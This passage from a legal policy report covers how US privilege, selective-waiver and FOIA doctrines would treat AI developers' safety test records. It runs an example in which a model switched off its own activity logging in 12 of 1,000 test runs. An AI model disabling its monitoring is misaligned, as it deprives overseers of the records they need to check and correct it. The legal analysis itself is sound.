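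Few frontier safety tests would meet the conditions that Workday met. Developers run these tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs, and the new laws require developers to report some of the findings. Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026) read the ruling in *Behind the Privilege Shield* as leaving raw facts and reports to regulators unprotected. A company could respond by running a thorough test under its lawyers' direction and a less thorough one to satisfy the regulator. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep the two kinds of testing separate. If AI developers followed that advice, the regulator might never see their frankest findings.

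Privilege also limits how a company can defend itself. Workday was able to keep its tests secret partly because it had not used them to argue in court that its software was fair. The judge held that mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet was not enough to waive privilege. A developer that wanted to prove it had taken reasonable care would have to give the plaintiff its records, including any good test results it relied on.

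### A privilege for honest self-criticism

Some companies have asked courts for a privilege that does not depend on a lawyer's involvement. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient's estate sought the minutes of hospital staff meetings reviewing patient care. A federal judge in Washington refused to order their release without a showing of exceptional need. The judge reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another frankly if their remarks could become evidence of malpractice, and that future patients would suffer as a result. Lawyers later tried to extend this "self-critical analysis privilege" to accident investigations, workplace discrimination reviews and other internal studies.

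In AI safety, such a privilege would let an engineer write that a safeguard is inadequate without creating evidence against her employer. American law already has a related rule for repairs. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the injured person generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. But that rule limits what a jury may hear and does not stop the plaintiff from finding out about the repair.

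Most federal courts have rejected the privilege or narrowed it severely. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), someone injured on a cruise ship sought the minutes of its safety committee. The Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews before an accident. The court reasoned that companies already have many reasons to conduct these reviews, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. In *Union Pacific Railroad v. Mower* (2000), the same court noted that it had never recognised the privilege. California's courts cannot create such a privilege for claims under state law, because the state's evidence code leaves that to the legislature. Courts that do accept the privilege have generally refused to apply it when a government agency asks for the documents.

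Judges also worry about plaintiffs, because a company's own records may be the only good evidence of what it knew. The Supreme Court has been sceptical of claims that disclosure will silence people. In 1990 it refused to create a privilege for the confidential reviews that universities use to decide who gets tenure, and doubted that reviewers would become much less candid. The reasoning in *Dowling* fits the interviews in the previous section, where most people doubted that companies would stop looking for weaknesses. It is less convincing as an answer to the other problem those interviews revealed, which is that lawyers make the written findings vaguer. A legislature could protect candid records if it thought that problem serious enough, but an AI developer cannot count on the courts to do it.

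### The three documents

In the example report, document A, the raw results of the 1,000 runs, is unprotected because the company ran the tests to find out how its model behaved and needed the results for its filing. The company might have had an argument like Workday's if lawyers had designed the tests to answer a legal question and kept the results from everyone else, but then it could hardly have used the results to improve the model or inform the government.

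Document B, the engineer's memo, is probably unprotected too. It gives a technical opinion about a safeguard, and colleagues need it to make a repair. The memo could be protected if a lawyer had asked the engineer for it to advise the company on its legal duties, as Upjohn's general counsel asked the managers about bribes. Even then, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask the engineer under oath whether the safeguard was adequate.

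Document C, the lawyer's assessment of liability, is probably protected as legal advice if the company kept it confidential and showed it only to people who needed it. It may also be work product if a lawsuit was already likely. Selective waiver would therefore matter mainly for document C, which a safety regulator needs least. The regulator would learn far more from A and B, which a plaintiff could probably obtain from the company even if it had never filed a report.

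## Does giving a privileged report to a regulator waive the privilege for everyone else?

Usually it does. A client who voluntarily shows a lawyer's memo to an outsider generally waives the privilege, which means losing the right to withhold the memo from anyone. Selective waiver would make an exception for disclosures to government. One federal appeals court accepted the exception in 1978, but nearly every other court to consider it has rejected it. Most of those cases involved companies that chose to cooperate with investigators, whereas AI developers will often file reports because a law requires them to.

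### How the exception began

Diversified Industries sold scrap copper. During a fight over control of the company, evidence emerged that it might have kept a slush fund to bribe its customers' purchasing agents. Its board hired a law firm to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, subpoenaed the firm's report, and Diversified handed it over without protest. A customer called Weatherhead, which was suing Diversified over the alleged bribes, then asked for the same report.

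In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1977), Judge Henley wrote for a three-judge panel that the report had never been privileged, because non-lawyers could have done the same investigation. In 1978 the full Eighth Circuit overruled the panel. It held that the report was privileged and that Diversified had waived the privilege only towards the SEC. The court explained the limited waiver in a single paragraph, saying that a complete waiver might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate wrongdoing and so protect shareholders and customers. The ruling came too late to help Diversified much, because Weatherhead had already obtained a copy of the report.

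### Why other courts refused

The D.C. Circuit took up the question next, in Judge Mikva's opinion in *Permian Corp. v. United States* (1981). Occidental Petroleum had given documents to the SEC, and the Department of Energy wanted them too. The court held that Occidental had waived attorney-client privilege. It reasoned that a client can refuse every request, even one from a friendly agency, but may not "pick and choose among his opponents". Occidental kept work-product protection for most of the documents because the trial judge had found that Occidental and the SEC had agreed to preserve it.

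Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, showed two federal agencies its lawyers' findings about alleged bribes in the Philippines, whose government later sued the company. In *Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines* (1991), the Third Circuit rejected selective waiver, reasoning that the privilege exists to make clients frank with their lawyers, while selective waiver would only make them more willing to talk to agencies. The court also found that Westinghouse had waived work-product protection, despite a confidentiality agreement, because the agencies were investigating the company and were therefore its adversaries.

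The Second Circuit was less strict in *Steinhardt Partners* (1993). An investment firm had given the SEC a memo about its trading in government bonds and asked for confidential treatment, but had no confidentiality agreement. The court held that the firm had waived work-product protection, but declined to make that the rule for every case because an agency might expressly promise secrecy or share a legal interest with the company. Two years later, a trial judge in New York accepted such a promise, but companies could not rely on the same result. Troutman's *Production "In Confidence" to the USAO & SEC Waives Work Product* describes a later New York case in which Judge Shira Scheindlin took the case-by-case approach and still ordered disclosure.

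The Sixth Circuit rejected selective waiver "in any of its various forms" in the Columbia/HCA litigation (2002). The hospital company had given its billing audits to the Justice Department under a confidentiality agreement, and private parties suing the company wanted them. The majority thought that private lawsuits also expose fraud, so it saw no principled way to limit an exception to the government. It also doubted that government agencies should help wrongdoers hide information from the public.

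Qwest, a telephone company, gave the SEC and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents during investigations of its business practices, and withheld another 390,000. Both agencies promised confidentiality, but each could disclose the documents whenever it decided that doing so would further its duties. According to Judge Murphy's opinion in *In re Qwest Communications International* (2006), prosecutors used some of the documents in a criminal trial and gave some to defendants in three criminal cases, and the Justice Department had not tracked who else had seen them. The Tenth Circuit refused to protect the documents from shareholders who were suing Qwest, partly because a judge would have had to work out which of the 220,000 pages were still secret.

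The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a lawyer had waived the privilege by giving documents to federal prosecutors. Marc Toberoff, a producer and lawyer, was managing the legal claims of the heirs of Superman's creators. A lawyer who had worked for him took documents from his files and sent them to DC Comics. Toberoff asked prosecutors to investigate the theft and gave them unredacted copies, after they promised not to pass the documents to private parties unless a law or court order required it. Judge O'Scannlain reasoned that a promise of secrecy made years after a client consulted a lawyer cannot have encouraged the client to speak frankly at the time. He also noted that Congress had considered selective waiver and declined to adopt it broadly.

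### Would regulators learn less without it?

The best argument for the exception is Judge Boggs's dissent in *Tennessee Laborers Health & Welfare Fund v. Columbia/HCA* (2002). Boggs wrote that because a company can refuse to hand over privileged documents even to the government, the more realistic alternative to disclosure to the government alone is no disclosure at all, rather than disclosure to everybody, as courts imagine. On that view, plaintiffs lose nothing from selective waiver, because without it they would not see the documents either.

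Whether Boggs is right depends on what the company would have done without selective waiver. Suppose plaintiffs could use a lawyer's memo to win an extra $20 million from an AI company. If showing the memo to a regulator is worth $5 million to the company in goodwill, the company will show it only under selective waiver. The regulator then learns something, and the plaintiffs are no worse off, since they wouldn't have got the memo under either rule. But if the regulator is threatening to block a model, showing the memo might be worth $30 million, and the company will show it under either rule. The regulator then learns nothing more under selective waiver, and the plaintiffs lose $20 million. Boggs accepted that some companies would disclose anyway, but he preferred to protect every disclosure because companies would find that rule easier to rely on.

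Courts have mostly assumed that companies would disclose even without selective waiver. Murphy found it significant that Qwest had handed over its documents even though shareholders were already suing it and almost every appeals court had rejected selective waiver. The Second Circuit had observed that companies kept cooperating with the SEC after such rulings. This evidence is biased, because a company that refuses to share its documents never ends up in a case about waiver. Even Qwest withheld 64% of its privileged pages, and nobody knows how many of those it would have shared if the law had protected them.

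Government agencies have not agreed on how much they need the exception. The Justice Department took no side in *Qwest*, even after the court asked for its views. The SEC asked Congress for a selective waiver law in 1984. It later filed a brief supporting the doctrine in a Delaware case, according to *Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty*.

Companies also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate in these cases. *The Costs of Waiver* (Miller, 2008) describes how the threat of indictment pushes companies to give prosecutors their internal investigation reports and interview notes. An AI safety office that can impose only modest fines has much less to offer or threaten. It would probably see fewer privileged documents than the SEC did, so the case for selective waiver is stronger for AI reporting than it was for Qwest.

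### Frankness with lawyers, and tactical use

Murphy also suggested that employees would tell the company's lawyers less if they knew that selective waiver let the company pass their words to the government with little harm to itself. The Third Circuit worried that lawyers who expect to show an investigation to an agency may avoid following up unfavourable evidence. Both fears are plausible for AI. For example, an engineer might not tell a lawyer that managers ignored a warning if the lawyer's notes were likely to reach a regulator.

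Courts also treat a client's willingness to show a document to the government as a sign that the client would have spoken to the lawyer without any privilege. Boggs pointed out that the client makes these two decisions at different times. A manager who confides in a lawyer in March does not know that the company will want to cooperate with an investigation in November. The privilege may have been essential to that conversation even if the company later gives it up willingly.

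One complaint about fairness to opponents is that the company might use the favorable parts of its legal files and hide the unfavorable ones. For example, it could show a court a lawyer's conclusion that its safeguards were reasonable but withhold the interviews that cast doubt on it. A judge can keep this from misleading the court by making the company produce the related documents or stop relying on the conclusion. The company could mislead a regulator in the same way, and the regulator may never learn that the interviews exist. Neither complete nor selective waiver prevents that, because in both cases the company decides what the regulator sees.

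The other complaint is that a plaintiff cannot see what the regulator saw. Boggs thought this objection weak because officials have no personal stake in the money at issue and usually choose their cases more carefully than private parties do. His argument depends on the government acting. If an understaffed safety office reads a damaging memo and does nothing, a lawsuit may be the only way to hold the company to account.

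### Does a company waive privilege when the law makes it disclose?

Federal courts accept that a client who is compelled to disclose privileged material does not waive the privilege, but they apply that principle strictly. In most of the reported cases, a subpoena alone was not enough to show compulsion. Westinghouse first asked a court to cancel a grand jury subpoena, but then withdrew its objection and produced the documents under a confidentiality agreement. The Third Circuit considered that disclosure voluntary, and said it would have decided differently if Westinghouse had kept objecting until a judge ordered it to comply.

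Toberoff's subpoena helped him even less, because he had asked prosecutors to issue it. The subpoena allowed him to black out privileged passages, but he blacked out nothing. O'Scannlain held that a subpoena does not by itself make disclosure involuntary if the recipient is not threatened with contempt and never claims the privilege. Privilege holders must act to protect the privilege even after the government seizes their documents. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant had waived privilege over a letter seized under a search warrant, because he did nothing for six months to get it back.

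Some judges have been more lenient. Henley's panel in *Diversified* said in a footnote that it would be reluctant to find a complete waiver when a company had merely obeyed an agency's subpoena. Judge Conner took a middle position in *Teachers Insurance v. Shamrock Broadcasting* (1981), ruling that an insurer that gave documents to the SEC under subpoena would lose the privilege unless it had expressly reserved it at the time. But Judge Getzendanner, another trial judge, applied the stricter approach of *Permian* to documents and testimony that a witness had given the SEC under subpoena.

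Unlike a subpoena, which usually asks for documents that already exist, a reporting law usually asks for information, and the company can write a new document to supply it. The company in the example report could give the government only the facts about how often, and in what circumstances, its model switched off activity logging, without mentioning the legal advice in document C, the lawyer's assessment of its liability.

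If the company attached document C to look more open, most federal courts would find a waiver because the law did not require that document, even though the rest of the filing was compulsory. The same could happen on a smaller scale if the summary repeated the lawyer's conclusion that the company would probably lose a lawsuit. Companies that tell the regulator more than the law requires are therefore most at risk.

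A legislature can also require companies to report legal advice, and a company that objected to the requirement and lost would have a good argument that it had not waived privilege. A few states go further and recognise a privilege for reports that the law requires. Murphy listed Alaska, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. Texas's privilege applies only where the law requiring the report grants it, so it would not automatically protect an AI safety filing.

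### Reports filed in California

California may treat compelled disclosure more generously. Under section 912 of its Evidence Code, a client waives attorney-client privilege by disclosing a significant part of a communication "without coercion" or by consenting to someone else's disclosure. Failing to claim the privilege when there is an opportunity can count as consent. A confidential disclosure does not waive the privilege if it is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the client consulted the lawyer.

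A state appeals court applied this section to a voluntary disclosure in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004). After discovering accounting problems, the company had its lawyers investigate and gave their report to the SEC and federal prosecutors under confidentiality agreements. Investors then asked for the report. The court held that McKesson had waived the privilege, because sharing the report with the government was not necessary to get legal advice, and that it had lost work-product protection by giving the report to a potential adversary. The court refused to create a selective waiver exception because the legislature decides the scope of privileges in California.

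In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2008), another appeals court held that energy companies did not waive the privilege when they gave documents to federal investigators, because they had been coerced. The plaintiffs accused the companies of manipulating natural gas prices and wanted the same documents. At the time, federal policy was to treat companies more harshly if they withheld privileged material. A company must take reasonable steps to protect its documents, but it need not resist the government until a judge threatens it with contempt.

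The two decisions can be reconciled, because McKesson had negotiated the terms on which it handed over its report, while the energy companies showed that they had acted under threat. An AI developer that files what California's reporting law demands, under threat of a fine, is more like the energy companies, but if it adds document C on its own initiative, it is more like McKesson. The case would be harder if officials hinted that they would treat the company worse unless it produced document C. The company could rely on *Regents*, especially if it had objected in writing, but the stricter rule of *Pacific Pictures* would apply to a federal claim in federal court.

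The parties in *Pacific Pictures* never argued that California's privilege law should govern the state-law claims, so the court applied federal law without deciding the point. A developer sued by injured Californians would have good reason to make that argument.

### What Federal Rule of Evidence 502 changed

When Boggs wrote, a company that gave the government one privileged document might have had to give plaintiffs every other privileged document on the same subject. McLoughlin notes that courts differed over when to find such an implied waiver and how far it extended. Congress narrowed the risk in 2008 by enacting Federal Rule of Evidence 502. If a company waives privilege by disclosing something to a federal agency, the waiver now extends to undisclosed material only if the waiver is intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering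 them together.

Suppose the company in the example report gives document C to a federal agency, and its lawyer has private notes of conversations with the engineers. A plaintiff could probably obtain document C but not the notes. That would change if the company quoted a reassuring passage from document C at trial, because the jury might then need the notes to judge whether the passage was misleading. The rule therefore removes much of the extra burden Boggs described, but it does not protect document C.

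This limit applies only to disclosures made in federal proceedings or to federal agencies. California's reporting law sends incident reports to a state agency, so a developer that includes legal advice in one cannot count on Rule 502 to limit any waiver.

Another part of the rule, 502(d), lets a federal judge order that disclosures connected with a case before the court will not waive privilege, and the order binds every other federal and state court. It mainly helps companies that must hand over millions of documents in a lawsuit and cannot afford to check each one for legal advice. A company that files a safety report usually has no case before a federal judge, so no judge can issue the order. Congress also stated that judges should not use 502(d) to let parties agree to selective waiver for an agency's investigation, and O'Scannlain relied on that statement when he rejected Toberoff's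 confidentiality letter.

The judges and lawyers who drafted Rule 502 included a selective waiver provision in their published 2006 draft. It covered disclosures to federal agencies exercising regulatory, investigative or enforcement powers. Most of the lawyers who commented opposed it, including many who represented companies. They feared that agencies would demand privileged documents more often once companies could no longer object that plaintiffs would get them too, and that employees would become less frank with company lawyers. Critics also argued that companies were already cooperating with agencies and that plaintiffs would lose evidence. In 2007 the drafting committee dropped the provision from its proposal and sent the wording to Congress separately, without recommending it, and Congress enacted the rule without the provision.

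*Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty* argues that a federal selective waiver law would override too much of the power of state attorneys general, who had been productive enforcers. This concern applies to AI as well, since the laws that require safety reports have so far come from the states.

### How Congress solved the problem for banks

Congress had already adopted selective waiver for one industry, banking. Bank examiners work inside banks for long periods and expect to see almost everything, including legal advice about loans and investigations. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress added in 2006, anyone who gives information to a federal banking agency, state bank supervisor or foreign banking authority in the course of supervision or regulation can still assert any privilege against everyone else. The bank does not need a confidentiality agreement or proof that the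 agency forced it to disclose.

The clause works only for the agencies it names. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the bureau took over some of the supervision of large banks, but Congress did not add it to the clause. Banks worried that documents they could safely show their old supervisor would lose their privilege if shown to the new one. In January 2012 the bureau tried to reassure them by arguing that it had the power to compel privileged documents, so banks would not be disclosing them voluntarily. It then issued a regulation meant to preserve the privilege. Banks still doubted that courts would accept an agency's opinion about the effect of its own demands, and in December 2012 Congress added the bureau to the clause.

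An AI safety agency that relied on compulsion alone would face the same doubts. The banking clause does not cover it, so it would need its own clause. A state clause would be less secure than a federal one, because federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims and might not honour the state clause. Rule 502 makes federal courts respect some state waiver rules when a company discloses something in a "state proceeding", but it is uncertain whether filing a report with a state agency counts as one.

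### Document C

Without a non-waiver clause, the company in the example report should expect to lose attorney-client privilege for document C if it voluntarily gives the document to a regulator. A confidentiality letter would help only in the few courts that might accept one, and the company cannot choose where injured people will sue. Losing in one court may also force the company to give the document to other plaintiffs. Qwest told the judges that if it had to produce its documents, its agreements with other plaintiffs would oblige it to share them with those plaintiffs too.

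The company might still protect the lawyer's opinions as work product if the lawyer wrote document C because a lawsuit was likely. An assessment written before the model's release would probably not qualify. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, has held that a company can give such opinions to the government without losing protection for them. Even Qwest was allowed to black out its lawyers' opinions before giving the documents to shareholders.

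A clause like the one in banking law would let the regulator read document C without making it available to plaintiffs. But a safety regulator might benefit more from seeing lawyer-directed tests like Workday's. A company with such tests has a strong reason to keep them from the government, and a non-waiver clause would remove that reason. The clause would also make it more attractive to put lawyers in charge of safety tests, since the company could then satisfy the regulator and still refuse to show the results to people its model had hurt.

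## Could the public obtain the reports through American freedom of information laws?

A journalist or a rival company can request a safety test report under FOIA without giving a reason. A federal agency would probably withhold most of the report, though, because FOIA exempts confidential business information and a 2019 Supreme Court ruling made that exemption easier to use. Some state laws protect companies less.

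FOIA applies only to federal agencies, and the American AI reporting laws now in force come from the states, so a FOIA request today would mainly turn up papers that developers gave government testers voluntarily. To see how FOIA would apply to a mandatory report, suppose Congress creates a federal AI safety office and the company in the example report files its summary there. The summary includes the figure of 12 runs in 1,000 and the engineer's opinion of the safeguard. A reporter asks the office for everything it has on the model.

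### Papers the agency has and papers it has only read

FOIA covers only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a case about court decisions that the department's tax lawyers received, the Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. An agency controls a document it acquires through its official work, whoever wrote it. The filed summary easily meets that test.

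Document A, the raw results, and document B, the engineer's memo, may not be agency records if the office never took copies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a study of diabetes drugs. The government had paid for the study, had relied on its findings and had a right to take the data from the researchers. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records because the government had never used that right. So if inspectors read the 1,000 test results on the company's premises and leave without copies, FOIA probably does not apply to the results, but it does cover any notes the inspectors take back to the office. An exemption may still allow the office to withhold what they copied down.

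A temporary copy is riskier for the company. When it is unclear who controls a document, the D.C. Circuit considers whether its author meant to give up control, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, whether officials have read or relied on it, and whether it is part of the agency's files. In 2011 the court held that a housing agency did not have to release documents it had acquired by taking over the mortgage company Fannie Mae, because nobody at the agency had read or relied on them. A safety inspector, by contrast, would have read the results and probably relied on them. The office also could not avoid FOIA by paying a contractor to store its files, because Congress extended the law to such files in 2007.

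### Is a safety finding commercial?

Exemption 4 is the exemption most likely to cover the summary. It protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that comes from a person outside the federal government and is privileged or confidential.

Trade secrets are a narrow category under this exemption. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the leading definition comes from a 1983 D.C. Circuit ruling that requires a direct link to the process of making a product. The same court later decided that information about an airbag's features and performance was not a trade secret. By that reasoning, the company's training methods might qualify, but the number of times its model switched off its logging would not.

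The company would therefore have to rely on the rest of the exemption, starting with the word "commercial". The D.C. Circuit has long read that word broadly, and in the 1983 case it accepted as commercial manufacturers' records of the health and safety experience of their products. Judge Pillard (2023) set a limit in a case where the federal Bureau of Prisons had withheld anything that could identify its suppliers of an execution drug. The court held that information has to be commercial in itself, and that a supplier's name does not become commercial just because the supplier might lose business if it were released.

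Judge Johnstone applied a similar rule for the Ninth Circuit in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). Journalists had asked for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex and race. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected. One of them, a security firm, argued that the number of guards it employed would reveal how many hours of guarding it could sell. Johnstone found the connection too indirect because sales and profits also depend on wages, schedules and overheads. The court ordered the department to release the reports.

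The figure of 12 in 1,000 is probably commercial under either court's approach, because it describes how a product behaves. Johnstone's own list of commercial information includes the product safety records from the 1983 case. A description of how the company organises its safety staff is less clearly commercial. In early 2021 a federal judge in Washington found that reviews of compliance systems at the bank HSBC were commercial, but three weeks later a judge in New York decided that the government had not shown the same for Volkswagen's compliance programme.

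Who ran the test also matters, because Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government generates itself. In 1969 a consumer group wanted the results of hearing aid tests that the Veterans Administration had run with its own staff and equipment. A federal judge in New York held that the agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside, so the exemption did not cover the results. If federal engineers ran the 1,000 tests themselves, the reporter could make the same argument. The company would reply that the results reveal confidential details of its model. It could cite a Ninth Circuit decision that applied the exemption to federal inspectors' own observations of the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins.

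### How mandatory reports became easier to withhold

For 45 years, the hardest part of Exemption 4 for companies was showing that information was confidential. In *National Parks* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that business information was confidential only if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. Most other appeals courts adopted some version of the test.

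The D.C. Circuit adopted a looser test for voluntary reports in *Critical Mass* (1992). A non-profit set up by nuclear power companies had been giving its safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission kept them private. The court held that volunteered information is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. It kept the stricter *National Parks* test for information that companies have to provide. That distinction makes sense if the main fear is that companies will stop sending reports, since the government can compel mandatory ones. But it would have given a developer obeying an AI reporting law less protection than one that volunteered the same findings.

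The Supreme Court ended the difference in treatment between voluntary and mandatory reports in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about food stamps. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government for each shop's yearly income from the programme. After a trial, a judge found that disclosure could cause the shops some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the government to release the figures. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the *National Parks* test because the statute does not mention competitive harm. He also saw no good reason to give the word "confidential" one meaning for voluntary reports and another for mandatory ones. He wrote that information is confidential at least where its owner actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy.

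By saying "at least", the Court left open whether a company needs a promise of secrecy. It did not have to decide, because the government had long promised the shops secrecy. Some judges have since assumed that a promise is required, while others treat the lack of one as only one factor to weigh. The Department of Justice advises agencies that a promise can be implied from the circumstances. Courts have been much more consistent when an agency tells companies in advance that it will publish what they send, and have generally held that the information is then not confidential. An AI safety office could therefore state on its reporting form which answers it will publish, such as the number of failures, and which it will keep private.

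A company also has to prove that it keeps the information private. Courts look for confidentiality agreements, restrictive markings and limits on which employees have access. This gives a company a reason to show its findings to fewer of its own engineers, as legal privilege does.

### Does the agency have to show that release would do harm?

Congress had already restored a harm requirement in 2016, although it did not apply to the Argus Leader's older request. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. Judges have disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. A federal judge in California decided that it was confidentiality itself, which would mean that every release does harm and the new rule changes nothing. A judge in Washington required genuine harm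 to the company's business that would also discourage others from giving the government similar information. An agency would find that hard to show for a report that the law compels.

The Second Circuit, the first appeals court to decide the question, took a middle position in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). It held that an agency withholding a company's records must show foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, but need not put a figure on the harm. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked the Food and Drug Administration for records on a muscular dystrophy drug made by Sarepta. A senior official had approved the drug even though the agency's reviewers unanimously recommended rejecting it because of weaknesses in the clinical studies, which had only twelve patients. Sarepta met the standard with a detailed statement of how rivals could use its study methods, and Seife's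 own expert conceded that the information might have a small value to competitors. Seife also argued that releasing the information would serve public health, but Judge Chin, writing for the court, replied that FOIA makes no exception for that.

Sarepta feared that rivals would copy its work. An AI company could make a similar argument for withholding its test methods, but a rival would learn little about building models from the figure of 12 in 1,000. The company would worry more that customers would believe the figure and leave. Courts have not settled whether losing customers in this way counts as competitive harm. Under the old test, the D.C. Circuit said in 1983 that competitive harm did not include embarrassing publicity or unhappy customers. But when the execution drug case returned to a trial judge, the judge accepted that suppliers might suffer "harassment, threats, and negative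 publicity leading to commercial decline", according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar 31 2024* (2024). If lost sales are enough, an agency can most easily justify withholding the findings that would most alarm the public.

The agency might also avoid the harm question. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal officials to release business secrets without legal authority, and the D.C. Circuit has held that it covers at least as much as Exemption 4 does. If the Act counts as a law prohibiting release, the 2016 rule has almost no effect on business information. Chin and Johnstone both left undecided whether the Act counts as such a law.

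### The 737 MAX test documents

The nearest precedent for an AI safety report concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Most of the causes involved flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor reading. Boeing later admitted that its staff had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about when the software could switch on. After a twenty-month review, the FAA let the redesigned plane fly again in November 2020.

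Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents behind that decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or blacked out most of them under Exemption 4. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), an opinion by Judge Tatel, the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency on every point.

Flyers Rights argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy, because the head of the FAA had promised Congress transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel considered these promises too general, especially since FAA policy forbade releasing a manufacturer's proprietary data without its permission. The court also let the FAA withhold its own comments on Boeing's submissions, because they would have revealed what Boeing had told the agency.

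Flyers Rights also argued that Boeing's methods of proving compliance had become a kind of secret law, since they determined what counted as safe enough. The court disagreed because Boeing had devised the methods for this one aircraft and nobody else had a right to use them. Finally, Flyers Rights asked the FAA to release whatever it could separate from the secrets. The FAA replied that this would leave only meaningless fragments, and Boeing said that even the tables of contents would give rivals a guide to its methods. The group had no evidence to the contrary, a common problem for requesters because they have not seen the documents.

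An AI developer could make most of Boeing's arguments about a detailed account of its tests. The reporter would have a better chance of getting the figure of 12 in 1,000, because the office could release it without explaining how the company designed the test. Flyers Rights did not raise foreseeable harm on appeal, so the case does not settle whether the office would have to release the figure. The case does show how little public interest matters under Exemption 4. The documents concerned a plane model whose crashes had killed 346 people and a company that had admitted deceiving its regulator, but neither fact was a legal reason to release them. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* describes how the same exemption has obstructed reporters and watchdog groups seeking information such as workplace injury records.

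### Secrecy that Congress writes into another law

Congress can avoid the uncertainties of Exemption 4 by making AI reports secret in a separate statute. FOIA's Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold material under such a statute if the statute leaves the agency no discretion to release it, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of material to be withheld. The agency then does not have to show that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

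Since 28 October 2009, Congress has also had to cite section 552(b)(3) of FOIA in any new statute of this kind. A law that told the office to keep safety reports "confidential" without citing that section might therefore fail to create an exemption, and the office would have to rely on Exemption 4. Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the citation rule. In December 2020, two appeals courts considered a 2012 statute that restricted the release of gun-tracing data but lacked the citation. The Ninth Circuit held that it did not create an exemption, while the Second Circuit held that it did, reasoning that the Congress of 2009 could not bind a later one.

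### Exemptions for security, internal advice, enforcement and banks

Classified records are exempt from disclosure, which could protect a report on how a model helps with biological weapons. But officials must classify the information properly, and a document's danger alone does not exempt it. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps showing how far an explosion at a munitions depot might reach. The Court suggested that the Navy could classify the maps or use a different exemption. Courts accept specific explanations of how disclosure would harm national security. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) lists an April ruling that let the Commerce Department withhold classified proposals to restrict exports to foreign companies.

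FOIA also exempts officials' internal deliberations. If an analyst in the safety office drafted advice on whether to act on the 12 failures, this exemption would probably let the office withhold the advice but not the company's summary, which isn't part of the government's deliberations. If the office opened an investigation, it could withhold the summary for as long as release would interfere with enforcement.

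Bank supervisors have the broadest protection, because Exemption 8 covers anything related to their examination reports. A case about HSBC shows how courts weigh the fear that publicity will make people less frank. The bank had admitted serious failures in its money-laundering controls and accepted an independent monitor to avoid prosecution. The journalist Jason Leopold requested the monitor's thousand-page report in 2019. Judge Rogers (2024) sent the case back to the trial court because the government had not shown that releasing each part would do harm.

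In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2026), let the government withhold the monitor's entire report on HSBC. The judge doubted that disclosure would make banks much less cooperative, since HSBC had agreed to cooperate fully or face prosecution. But he accepted that employees might be more guarded if they expected their words to become public, and thought this justified withholding the findings based on what they had told the monitor, though not the passages about procedure. He allowed the whole report to be withheld because the British financial regulator had said in a sworn statement that it might stop sharing confidential information if American courts released any part of it. In *Leopold v. DOJ*, the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce have asked the appeals court to uphold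 the ruling.

Exemption 8 would not cover an AI safety office, but the judge's reasoning about candour could apply to one. The interviews with breach lawyers support that reasoning. The evidence in the HSBC case was weaker than the interviews because it consisted of predictions by regulators, prosecutors and a bank, all of whom wanted the report kept secret.

### The company's chance to object

Before releasing the summary, the safety office would have to notify the company, consider its objections and explain any decision to overrule them. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to do this when someone requests business information that a company has marked as confidential. The process often turns into a negotiation. The Food and Drug Administration and Sarepta spent a month adding and removing redactions, and Boeing dropped some objections after the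 FAA disagreed with them. A company that ignores the notice may lose confidentiality. The Labor Department, for example, released the workforce reports of every contractor that did not object.

If the office decides to release the summary anyway, the company can sue to stop it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the car maker tried to block the release of workforce reports it had filed as a defence contractor. The Supreme Court held that FOIA gave Chrysler no right to secrecy, because the exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. But Chrysler could ask a court to overturn the agency's decision to release the reports under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, and argue that the Trade Secrets Act forbade the release.

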